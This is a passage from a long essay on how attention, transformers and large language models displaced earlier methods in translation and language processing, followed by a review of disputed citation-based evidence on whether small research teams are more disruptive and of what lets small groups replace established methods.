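At the Université de Montréal, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, argued that squeezing every sentence into a list of fixed length was the real problem. Earlier networks did much worse on long sentences. Their encoder instead kept a separate list $h_j$ for each source word. Before producing output word $i$, the decoder compared its current state with every $h_j$, turned the results into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to one, and took the weighted average:

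$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, h_j$$

They described this as a mechanism of attention. The weights often matched what a human translator would expect. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it put most weight on "Area" to produce "zone", then worked backwards through the English phrase.

With otherwise similar networks, attention raised BLEU from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5, still well below the phrase-based system's 33.3. Much of the gap came from the network's 30,000-word vocabulary, since any word outside it was replaced with a marker for "unknown". On sentences without such words, the network scored 36.2 and the phrase-based system 35.6. That comparison leaves out the sentences the network was worst at, but it suggested the weakness might be fixable. The phrase-based system had also been trained on an additional 418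 million words of French text that the network did not use.

At this point, it would have been reasonable to expect neural networks to become components of conventional translation systems. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) describes a network that scored phrases for a conventional system, and the combination reached a BLEU score of about 34.5. Sutskever and colleagues used their networks to choose among 1,000 candidate translations from the phrase-based baseline and reached 36.5, nearly two points more than the networks scored alone.

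Neural systems established themselves in the translation competitions of the next two years. In 2015 the Montreal group's neural system was among the best for English to German. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) then reported a record score of 23.0 on the 2014 English-to-German test, using eight networks combined. Attention added 2.8 points in its basic form and another 0.9 in a version that used only part of the sentence at a time, while dropout, familiar from AlexNet, added 1.4. In 2016 a University of Edinburgh group entered neural systems in eight translation directions, and human judges ranked them best or joint best in most of these among systems trained only on the supplied data. The group had overcome both earlier handicaps by splitting rare words into smaller pieces and by machine-translating ordinary target-language text back into the source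 language to make more training pairs.

That same year, Google built a much larger recurrent system that used attention and had eight layers in both the encoder and the decoder. The change from phrase-based to neural translation took about two years. Unlike the networks in speech recognition, the translation networks eventually replaced the whole system.

### How the transformer uses attention

Recurrent networks make poor use of GPUs because they process a sentence one word at a time. Vaswani and colleagues kept the attention mechanism and removed the recurrence. Their model, the transformer, uses self-attention, which updates each word's representation with information from the other words in the sentence.

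The network multiplies each word's list of numbers by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. A query is roughly a description of what a word needs from the others, a key describes what a word offers, and the value is the information it passes on. The match between two words is the dot product of one's query and the other's key, which means multiplying corresponding numbers and adding up the results. For a whole sentence, with the queries, keys and values stacked in matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$,

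$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights add up to one.

In the sentence "The cat slept because it was tired", the network might update "it" using just three of the words. With invented numbers, the query for "it" could be (2, 0, 1, 0), so $d_k = 4$ and $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$.

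| Word | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| slept | (0, 3, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
| it | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (5, 5) |

The output is the weighted average of the values, about (7.1, 2.9). The new representation of "it" comes mostly from "cat". The model learns this link through backpropagation, which adjusts the three matrices until the weights help with the task.

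Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ offsets the large dot products that long queries and keys tend to give. Without it, the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one word, and training would barely change the matrices. The standard model runs eight of these calculations, called heads, side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices. A single head of the same total size scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting. Attention by itself does not account for word order, so the researchers add a signal for each position to the input.

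For $n$ tokens with $d$ numbers each, self-attention needs a number of operations proportional to $n^2 d$, compared with $n d^2$ for a recurrent layer. With $d = 512$, self-attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a 50-token sentence, but about ten times as many for a 5,000-token text. The design therefore suited the sentence-length texts of translation but required much more computation for long documents.

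| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Compute for English–German (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system, 2016 | 24.6 | 39.9 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Best earlier ensemble (convolutional) | 26.4 | 41.3 | $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Transformer, base version | 27.3 | 38.1 | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Transformer, large version | 28.4 | 41.8 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ |

The most informative comparison is with Google's recurrent system of the year before. On English to German, the large transformer used the same compute and scored 3.8 points higher. The base version, which trained in twelve hours, beat every earlier system on this pair. The English to French results were less impressive. The base version did worse than the recurrent system, and the large one beat the best ensemble by only half a point. The paper gives the large version's score as 41.0 in one place,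 which would put it slightly behind that ensemble. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes a set of tests for AI hardware, includes both Google designs and treats the transformer as the more accurate on English to German.

### From a "flash in the pan" to the whole field

These results did not immediately convince people who worked on language, including some who were well placed to judge them. Quanta Magazine asked 19 current and former researchers to recall the period. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, heard Jakob Uszkoreit present the transformer at a Google workshop, where he stressed how little the design owed to any knowledge of language. Pavlick remembers the audience mostly concluding that it was "all just hacks". The linguist Thomas McCoy recalls a research team deciding that summer that transformers were a passing fad. Christopher Potts of Stanford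 also missed the paper's importance, and thinks its effect would have been very hard to predict from reading it. These memories were collected years later and may not be representative, and one student in a Texas reading group did sense a turning point.

Most language-processing researchers changed their minds about which methods to use after October 2018, when Google released BERT. Google trained a transformer on a large body of ordinary text by hiding some words and having the network predict them. Other researchers could then use a fairly small number of labelled examples to adapt it to a task such as answering questions. BERT broke records on many benchmarks at once. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, remembers people dropping many projects, and Anna Rogers recalls her group deciding that they would have to work on BERT. Sam Bowman checked entries to a leading benchmark and noticed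 that a growing share of the gains came from scaling up old or simple ideas. Most people around him assumed that transformers would need another breakthrough to get much better than BERT.

OpenAI tested that assumption with GPT-3 in June 2020. The model was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, its predecessor, and users could give it new tasks by describing them in a few lines of text. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on the dissertation topics of recent doctoral students and thought that five years of a student's work could now take a month. Potts tried to use logic questions to show that it was just a party trick, but conceded to his group that it was more than that. Yejin Choi, also at Stanford, judged its common sense to be about two-thirds good, whereas GPT-2's had been nearly useless.

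GPT-3 also met a kind of resistance that AlexNet had not. OpenAI kept the code private and charged for access, so many academics disapproved of publishing studies of it. Some called such work "API science", after the paid interface, because researchers outside OpenAI could not reproduce the results. Bowman adds that the people scaling up language models had never had much contact with academic language researchers, who saw them as outsiders. Researchers also disagreed fiercely about whether a system trained only on text could understand anything. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that it could not, comparing such a model to an octopus that learns to imitate human messages without knowing anything about life on land.

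The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended most of the hesitation about large language models, regardless of whether people thought the models understood language. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI says that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. At a major conference the following week, someone asked whether it would be the last one. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, dismissed part of its research team and told the rest to work on building or adapting large models. One doctoral student recalls that almost all the presentations at the same conference a year later were about prompting and evaluating language models.

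Transformers displaced recurrent networks within about two years, much as one network design had displaced another before. Replacing separate systems for separate tasks with one general model took closer to six years from the 2017 paper, and this second change was the one that left people without their research topics. The sense of crisis also came later than in Kuhn's account. Few people seem to have thought the field was in trouble in 2017. Michael calls it "a field in crisis" by the summer of 2022, when the new models already existed and people disagreed about what to make of them.

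The interviewees disagree on whether this was a paradigm shift. Rogers thinks it wasn't, because researchers had been training models on large amounts of text to help with other tasks since at least 2013. Potts thinks the sign of a paradigm shift is that people stop asking questions they used to consider important, such as how to tell whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion. Both can be right, because the principle was old but researchers' daily work changed about as much as it ever has in the history of AI.

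### Recurring features

The dates in this table are approximate, because nobody recorded the month in which most of a field switched.

| Field | Early team | Employer | Time to dominance | Who scaled it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 3 authors (2009) | University of Toronto | 3–4 years | Microsoft, Google, IBM |
| Translation | 3 authors on each of two papers (2014) | Google; mainly Université de Montréal | About 2 years | Google, with university groups |
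| Language processing | 8 authors (2017) | Google | About 2 years for transformers, 6 for general LLMs | Google, OpenAI |

In speech and translation, the new methods at first performed about as well as the established ones or worse. They attracted interest because there was evidence that they could improve, such as the Toronto network's unusual errors or the strong translation scores on sentences without unknown words. In each case, a larger demonstration then persuaded the field. The transformer's first benchmark result was already a clear improvement, but it took BERT to show that the design mattered beyond translation.

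The new methods could at first be added to existing systems. Speech researchers could replace one component and keep their decoder, and translation researchers could use a neural network to rank the output of a phrase-based system. Attention supplemented recurrent networks for three years before replacing them. This made the new methods easy to try, but for a time it also made it seem likely that the established methods would absorb them.

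Large companies were involved early in all three fields. Microsoft researchers were working with the Toronto group on speech within a year of the first result, and one of the two 2014 translation papers came from Google, as did the transformer. Teams grew as the models did. The BERT paper had four authors and the GPT-3 paper had 31. The university groups in Toronto and Montreal still supplied decisive ideas, including attention, on which the transformer depends. But neither group had to make its method dominant on its own, and it is hard to say how long that would have taken.

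## Do small teams disrupt research more than large teams?

Three people wrote the AlexNet paper, three wrote the paper that introduced attention, and eight wrote the transformer paper. These papers are famous because they succeeded, so we can't use them to judge whether small teams succeed more often than large ones. About 96% of the 47 million papers analysed in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) have fewer than ten authors. Small teams would therefore have produced most breakthroughs in science even if team size made no difference. The open question is whether a paper by three people is more likely to displace earlier work than a paper by thirteen.

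Researchers have compared small and large teams using the disruption index, a measure based on citations. They have reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they disagree about how longer reference lists affect the index.

### How the disruption index works

Funk and Owen-Smith proposed the index in 2017 to classify patents. It rests on a simple idea. If a paper displaces the work it drew on, later researchers will cite the paper and stop citing that work. If the paper extends the earlier work, they will tend to cite both. For any paper, the index uses three counts of later papers:

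- $N_F$ is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- $N_B$ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- $N_R$ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is

$$DI = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

A paper's disruption score is 1 if all later papers that cite it or its sources cite only the paper itself, and -1 if they all cite both. Researchers call papers with negative scores developmental or consolidating.

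If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and at least one of its references, and 12 cite only its references, then $DI = (6-2)/20 = 0.2$, and the new paper is mildly disruptive.

Now suppose the same paper had a longer reference list. The same eight papers still cite it, but two of the six that cited none of its original references do cite one of the added ones, so they move from $N_F$ to $N_B$. Other papers cite the added references but not this paper, which raises $N_R$ from 12 to 32. The index is now $(4-4)/40 = 0$. The score has gone from mildly disruptive to neutral, although the research and its influence are the same. The larger $N_R$ alone would have halved the score, and moving the two papers brought it to zero.

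### The 2019 finding

The best-known claim about team size comes from *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), a preprint whose final version appeared in *Nature* in 2019. The final version covered 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. The preprint covered more than 50 million and already contained the main result. As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption, measured by percentile rank, fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption.

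People who like to work alone may differ from people who join large groups, so Wu and colleagues also compared papers by the same scientist. Each additional author lowered the disruption index by 0.00027 across all scientists and by 0.00018 within one scientist's papers, so about two-thirds of the effect remained. Slightly more than 60% remained when they also controlled for each article's topic.

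These coefficients are very small for an index that runs from -1 to 1. The effect looks much larger in percentiles because most papers score close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper far up or down the ranking.

The evidence on patents and software is also thinner than the total suggests. The preprint's software result is based on only 26,900 of 16 million projects, because few had the links that the researchers treated as citations. For patents, they used only citations supplied by applicants. They left out those added by patent examiners because examiners cite competing technologies, not necessarily the ones an inventor built on. But when they used examiner citations instead, in a check on patents from 2009, the result reversed and disruption rose with team size.

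The 2019 paper tested its result against thirteen other factors, which Lin, Li and Wu (2025) list in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. They include discipline, publication year, journal, topic, self-citation and number of citations, but not the length of the reference list.

### Citation inflation

Reference lists have grown a great deal. According to Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, the average paper had nine references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. Scientists also publish more papers every year, so the total number of citations doubles about every 14 years. Petersen and his colleagues call this citation inflation, and rewrite the index to show its effect:

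$$DI = \frac{(N_F - N_B)/(N_F + N_B)}{1 + N_R/(N_F + N_B)}$$

The numerator of this fraction always lies between -1 and 1, but the denominator has no upper limit and grows roughly in proportion to the length of reference lists. Average scores therefore drift towards zero over the years as reference lists get longer, whether or not research becomes less disruptive.

Teams grew over the same decades, so a change over time can look like an effect of team size in a study that doesn't account for it. Petersen and colleagues examined three million papers from 1990 to 2009, controlling for references, citations and publication year, and counted only citations from the first five years after publication. In this analysis, the index rose by about 0.01 as teams grew from one author to ten, the opposite of the 2019 result. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) again found a slight rise in a follow-up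 with 7.8 million articles, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. The gap between teams of two and teams of 25 was 0.09 standard deviations, which they consider too small to matter for policy.

The follow-up also includes something close to an experiment. In 2011 the journal *PNAS* began offering a longer, online-only format alongside its usual one. Articles in the two formats had similar team sizes and citation counts, but the long ones averaged 57 references, compared with 41 for the others. The long articles scored slightly closer to zero, and their longer reference lists accounted for the whole gap.

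The same problem affects the claim by Park, Leahey and Funk, published in *Nature* in 2023, that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. Many people took this as a sign that science was slowing down. Petersen and colleagues simulated a growing body of literature and found that average disruption fell while reference lists kept growing, and began to recover once the lists stopped growing. Holst and colleagues noticed that many older records listed no references, often because the database had lost them. Such a paper automatically scores 1, since nobody can cite references it doesn't have, so these records made the early decades look more disruptive than they were. Macher and colleagues found a similar gap in the early patent records. Some of the measured decline is certainly an artefact, and perhaps most of it is, so it is weak evidence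 that breakthroughs are becoming rarer.

### Slow recognition

Lingfei Wu, the first author of the 2019 study, and two colleagues replied that five years is too short a window. Small teams' papers tend to attract attention later than large teams' papers, so an early count misses much of their influence. Lin and colleagues reran the regression from Petersen's 2023 paper on groups of papers with one to 25 years of citations. They reproduced the positive effect at five years but found a negative effect at ten, 20 and 25. The groups came from different publication years, which might have explained the change, but the researchers found the same reversal in 677,000 papers from 2005 when they measured them after five years and again with a much longer window.

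This is a good answer to the positive result, since the regression already controlled for references and citations, but it doesn't address the objection that the effect is tiny.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tested how much the answer depends on such choices. They ran 320 versions of the analysis on 108,000 papers from 2000 to 2005, covering every combination of the choices where the two sides differed, along with several variants of the index. Only 69% of the versions gave a statistically significant negative effect. They then kept the 60 versions they considered defensible, which all compare papers by the same scientist, control for citations and allow at least ten years for citations to accumulate. Of these, 58 gave a significant negative effect and none gave a significant positive one.

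Even the largest of these effects was under 2% of a standard deviation per additional author. On the average estimate, teams of two and seven differ by about 5% of a standard deviation, while a typical scientist and one in the most disruptive tenth differ by about 30%. Who is on a team therefore matters far more than its size. The papers came almost entirely from natural science and medicine, so the result may not apply to computing.

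### Huang and Xie's challenge

In October 2026, Huang and Xie at Princeton argued that the small-team advantage came from how the disruption index is calculated, and that larger teams are in fact more disruptive. They first confirmed that larger teams cite more references, and that the average index falls steeply as a paper's reference list grows to about 30, then levels off near zero. To see how much of this fall came from the calculation alone, they shuffled the citations among papers, keeping the number each paper made and received nearly the same. About 85% of the fall remained, even though shuffling destroys any real pattern of papers displacing earlier work.

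Single-author papers tend to have the shortest reference lists, so the researchers then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until every team size had the same distribution of list lengths. They recalculated the index using citation windows of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30 years, and with no limit. At every window, the index fell with team size before the deletions and rose with it afterwards, so slow recognition of small teams' work cannot explain the reversal.

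The deletions may overcorrect, however. Randomly cutting a list of 40 references to 20 will often remove the one or two sources that later papers cite most, which an author who chose only 20 would have kept. Papers by large teams therefore lose important predecessors and look more disruptive, while single-author papers lose nothing. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors a paper has as well as how many, and they present the exercise as a diagnosis of the index, not an estimate of team size's effect.

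Their second approach leaves the lists intact. The One-Reference Disruption Index, or 1D, compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. For a paper with $R$ references,

$$1D = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_R}{R}, \qquad d_r = \frac{f_r - b_r}{f_r + b_r + s_r}$$

where $f_r$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but not reference $r$, $b_r$ is the number that cite both, and $s_r$ is the number that cite only the reference. Adding a reference adds one more term to the average and leaves the other terms unchanged.

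Average 1D rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It increased with team size in all four broad domains of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. If these averages are right, the difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, much larger than anything in the earlier dispute. But a figure in the paper's supplement shows a rise of only 0.019 between the same two groups, which would be about an eighth of a standard deviation. Both results exclude uncited papers, which make up 39% of single-author papers and 14.5% of those with ten or more authors.

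### Six sets of prizewinning papers

To validate 1D, Huang and Xie tested whether it could identify papers that experts had honoured. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen honoured paper ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Honoured papers | Number tested | Standard index | 1D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
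| *Physical Review* Milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |

The standard index ranked *Science*'s breakthroughs below ordinary papers about three-quarters of the time, while 1D did well on all six sets.

The results for the two computer-science sets differ considerably. The standard index did better on the Turing Award papers than on any other set, so 1D had less room to improve on it, and 38 papers are too few to conclude much. The Test of Time set is larger, and it is close to what a study of changing methods needs because conferences give these awards to papers that have proved important years later. On this set, the standard index was barely better than chance. But most of the set's twelve conference series cover areas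 such as databases, networking and software. Three cover computer vision, and the main machine learning and language-processing conferences are missing.

### Does the new index reward fame?

Honoured papers also tend to be heavily cited, and 1D gives heavily cited papers an advantage. Suppose that 1,000 papers cite a famous paper and 100 papers cite one of its references. Even if all of those 100 also cite the famous paper, the score for that reference is $(900-100)/1{,}000 = 0.8$, which looks highly disruptive. If only 100 papers had cited the famous paper, the same complete overlap would have given $(0-100)/100 = -1$. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) state in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that, in general, a reference with less than half as many citations as the paper citing it can never produce a negative score. Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones,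 and 1D weights them all equally, so the obscure ones can pull the average up.

Their main example is a 1995 paper by Davis and colleagues on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that appears in some gases close to absolute zero. Another group had produced it in rubidium a few months earlier. The Davis group produced a much larger sample in sodium, and later papers usually cite both. The Davis paper scores -0.55 on the standard index, which fits an extension of someone else's discovery. It scores -0.59 against the rubidium paper alone but around 0.9 against older papers on magnetic and optical traps, and these higher scores help raise its 1D to 0.61. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the standard index classes as developmental, 1D classes 106 as disruptive.

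*Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (Zhou, Zhang and Bi, 2026) compared the standard index and 1D with a plain citation count. On five sets of honoured papers, the average scores were 0.95 for the citation count, 0.88 for 1D and 0.47 for the standard index. The citation count scored highest on every set, including the Turing Award set, where it scored 0.83 and 1D scored 0.73. Combining 1D with the citation count improved the result on only one set, by less than half a percentage point. Huang and Xie had checked that the number of references alone could not explain their results, but they did not make the same check for citations.

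Zhou and colleagues recognise that the comparison is harsh. Prizewinning papers attract so many citations that almost no measure can identify them better than a citation count, and a prize doesn't prove that a paper displaced anything. The team also found that 1D gives review articles higher scores than original research, even though reviews summarise existing work. 1D scores also rise with the length of a paper's reference list, more strongly than scores on the standard index fall. The award tests therefore show that 1D is good at finding famous papers, but not whether it finds disruptive ones.

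This matters for the team-size result because larger teams' papers receive more citations on average. An index that favours cited papers would rise with team size even if larger teams displaced nothing. Comparing large and small teams' papers with equal numbers of citations would help separate this effect from actual displacement. Huang and Xie also define a version of 1D that gives heavily cited references more weight, which should reduce the problem, but they report their main results for the unweighted version.

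Wu's group also compared papers that already had equally long reference lists, which avoided deleting any references. Lin and colleagues found that, among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, teams were more likely than single authors to write papers in the lowest 5% of the standard index, especially teams of ten or more. This suggests that large teams produce more strongly developmental work, but it doesn't directly show that small teams produce more disruptive work. The group also reports that the standard index has no consistent trend with list length once team size is fixed. The shuffled citations and the *PNAS* comparison make that harder to accept.

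Leibel and Bornmann's analysis gives some further support to the 2019 paper. Half of its 60 preferred versions control for the number of references, and at least 28 of those 30 still found a negative effect of team size. Small teams probably score slightly higher on the standard index for reasons other than short reference lists, but the difference is too small to help predict where a breakthrough will come from.

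Huang and Xie studied only publications, so the 2019 results for patents and software have not been retested with the new index. Citation inflation affects patents too. In software, a "citation" means that a programmer copied another project's code, which is a different kind of influence from a citation in a publication.

### Evidence from AI research

None of these studies provides much evidence about AI. Wu and colleagues found their pattern in about 90% of disciplines, and the consistent exceptions included engineering and computing. They attributed the exceptions to their data, which covered only journals, while computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. The AlexNet and transformer papers both appeared at conferences. The exceptions could reflect missing data or a real difference between fields.

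No study seems to have directly tested whether small teams are more disruptive within AI. The closest is *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which examined AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Papers written entirely by company researchers scored 42% higher on the disruption index than papers written entirely by academics, while the academic papers combined earlier work in more unusual ways. Both differences remained after controlling for team size, subfield, seniority and prestige, so the type of employer seems to matter separately from the number of authors. The companies' higher disruption scores also fit poorly with the idea that disruption comes from outsiders.

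AI also has the conditions that make the index most misleading. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, the average reference list grew from about 11 entries in 1987 to 61 in 2022, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026). The number of authors per paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024. Any comparison across these decades would therefore find higher scores for smaller teams, even if team size had no effect on the scores.

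Recent author counts are also hard to interpret. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) reports an average of 4.4 authors per AI preprint in 2021 and 5.5 in 2025. The average for papers written only by company researchers rose from 4.6 to more than eight in three years. The work may need more people, or companies may list more of the people who helped. Author counts don't show how much each person contributed, so eight equal contributors are counted the same way as three people with five assistants.

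### What citations can show about a change of method

Even a perfect disruption index would compare a paper only with the works in its reference list, which may hardly include the method it replaces. A paper that revives an old idea and makes it dominant can therefore look like routine progress. AlexNet replaced hand-designed image features, but it built on earlier neural networks, including the Swiss group's, and each later paper that cited AlexNet together with one of those networks lowered AlexNet's score. Similarly, the transformer replaced recurrent networks by building on attention, so a paper that cites both the transformer and the Montreal group's work on attention counts as evidence that the transformer was developmental.

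People also cite papers for many reasons, such as to criticise them, to please a reviewer, or because everyone else does. Larregue and Gingras (2026) argue in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that citing is a complex social practice, and that researchers have used the index without checking whether it matches the idea of disruption. Authors also stop citing methods that have become too familiar to need a reference. Few people who train a neural network today cite the 1986 paper on backpropagation, though nearly all of them use the method.

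The statistics also cover much more than the replacement of a field's main method. The most disruptive 5% of tens of millions of papers is more than a million papers, and only a handful of them can have changed how most people in a field work. We can infer very little about those few from a small average difference across the whole literature. Most of the comparisons are also between teams that are small by ordinary standards. Nobel-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for ordinary papers of the same field and period. Huang and Xie treat this as evidence for large teams, but a team of six or seven is still smaller than the one that wrote the transformer paper.

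Citations are better at showing when attention moved from one method to another. A researcher could choose a method and its replacement, such as SIFT and AlexNet, and count how many papers each year cite one, the other or both. This uses the same three counts as 1D but avoids averaging over dozens of references unrelated to the change. The yearly counts would date the shift and show whether citations to the older method declined or continued alongside those to the new one. Testing whether team size contributed would also require the same counts for new methods that failed to replace established ones.

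## What lets a small group replace an established method quickly?

Since team size predicts so little, the speed of a change like the one in computer vision must depend mostly on other circumstances. Somebody has to spend months or years on a method that most colleagues consider unpromising, and then those colleagues have to give up what they were doing. The conditions that encourage people to work on such a method differ from those that lead a field to adopt it, and a few of them conflict.

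### Why a few people make an unpopular bet

A small group loses less when an idea fails. If three people spend a year on one that doesn't work, they lose three years of labour but delay no product. Its members also have fewer people to convince. A team of $n$ people contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs who might disagree, or three for a team of three and 435 for a team of 30. Before the ImageNet contest, Ilya Sutskever mainly had to persuade Alex Krizhevsky to enter.

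Large companies have reasons to avoid betting on unproven methods. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from across the history of AI research for *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024). A principal scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was the path of least resistance, because it guaranteed some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable. But a company can let a few employees try something odd, and it can afford more failures than a university can. The transformer came out of Google, so a small group can have low stakes and easy coordination inside a large company.

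People also hesitate to leave a method they are good at. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in the decade before deep learning took over. They scored how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each additional paper a researcher had published in the previous year was associated with a score about three points higher. Researchers with more co-authors, or with long-standing ones, also changed less, though each additional co-author was associated with an increase of only about 0.6 points.

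After 2012, papers that stayed close to their authors' earlier work attracted fewer citations. A 10-point increase in similarity was associated with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower. This difference was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. However, researchers who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers, so doing so may have been sensible for anyone judged on output. These findings are associations, and when Bao and colleagues compared 926 matched pairs of researchers, the difference in citations was only about one point and could have been due to chance.

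### What outsiders do when a leader dies

Economists have examined the influence of established scientists more directly in biomedicine. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They took the papers each scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life and found related work with a program that matches articles by content, which gave them 3,076 narrow subfields. They then compared how publication changed after the death in these subfields with how it changed over the same period in 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. A general rise or fall in publishing would affect both groups, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

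After a scientist died, their former collaborators published much less in the subfield, and other people published more. In Azoulay and colleagues' 2015 working paper, articles by non-collaborators rose by 8.6% on average. The subfields as a whole grew by around 7%, according to the American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019). The growth came mainly from people new to the subfield, not from the dead scientist's rivals within it. Newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited.

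Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to discourage outsiders. The eminent scientists do not seem to have kept them away by controlling grants or journals, but fewer outsiders entered the field where the scientist's close collaborators had influence over funding or publication.

This is good evidence that newcomers bring different ideas, but weaker evidence about how paradigms are replaced. "It's not a revolution," Azoulay said of the 7%. The study covers normal science in one domain, and it notes that research on actual paradigm shifts has found little support for the idea that established scientists accept them more slowly than novices do. Computer vision changed methods while its leaders were still alive. Jitendra Malik, who had doubted neural networks, helped write the paper that persuaded many of his colleagues.

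### When knowing less helps

How well researchers know one another's results also matters, and sometimes knowing less is better. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman imagines four medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each tests the treatment they think is better, so only two of them produce evidence about the new one.

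Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both tests happen to go slightly against it. Each such result has a probability of 40% if the treatment is better and 60% if it is worse, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds in the treatment's favour by 2/3. If the researchers share their results, the odds for the most optimistic of the four become

$$\frac{0.66}{0.34} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.86,$$

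which is a probability of 46%. She gives up on the new treatment, and so does everyone else. Nobody will test it again, so nobody will discover the mistake. The chance of two such misleading results is 16%. If she had seen only her own result, her probability would have been about 56%, and she would have run another test.

Zollman then simulated larger groups 10,000 times each, and tried every possible pattern of connections among up to six people. Sparsely connected groups settled on the better option more often, but took longer. Stubbornness can have the same effect as sparse connections, because people with extreme initial beliefs keep testing an option after others have dropped it. Geoffrey Hinton, who kept working on neural networks while they were out of favour, seems a good example. However, simulated groups that were both sparsely connected and stubborn never agreed.

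*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that isolation helps only under a narrow set of conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. With a wider gap, a larger group or more data per researcher in each round, sparse networks lost their advantage but were still slower.

Neural networks before 2012 may well have been in that narrow range. Few people worked on them, data was scarce, and differences were often small. The Toronto speech network, for example, beat its best predecessor by 1.4 points. AlexNet's ten-point lead was far outside the range, and by then it was better for news to spread quickly. The models can't show that isolation saved neural networks, but they explain how a few poorly connected believers could be useful to a field that thinks they are wrong.

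### The burden of knowledge

All this assumes that a few people can know enough to do the work. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Jones (2008) argues that this gets harder as knowledge accumulates, because each generation has to learn what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything. People can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but specialists need one another. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, possibly the only person who knew how.

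Jones's data on American patents fits this argument. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the 1990s, and it rose in all 36 technology categories. Teams were also larger in fields where patents built on longer chains of earlier patents.

The argument applies better to work within an established method than to replacing one, because a replacement can make much of the accumulated knowledge unnecessary. Someone entering computer vision in 2010 had to learn about descriptors, encodings and how to combine them. Three years later, a newcomer could skip most of that. The amount to learn then starts to grow again around the new method, which is probably one reason the GPT-3 paper had 31 authors. Even at the end of Jones's period, teams were still very small, with an average of 2.33 inventors.

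### Winning with a score

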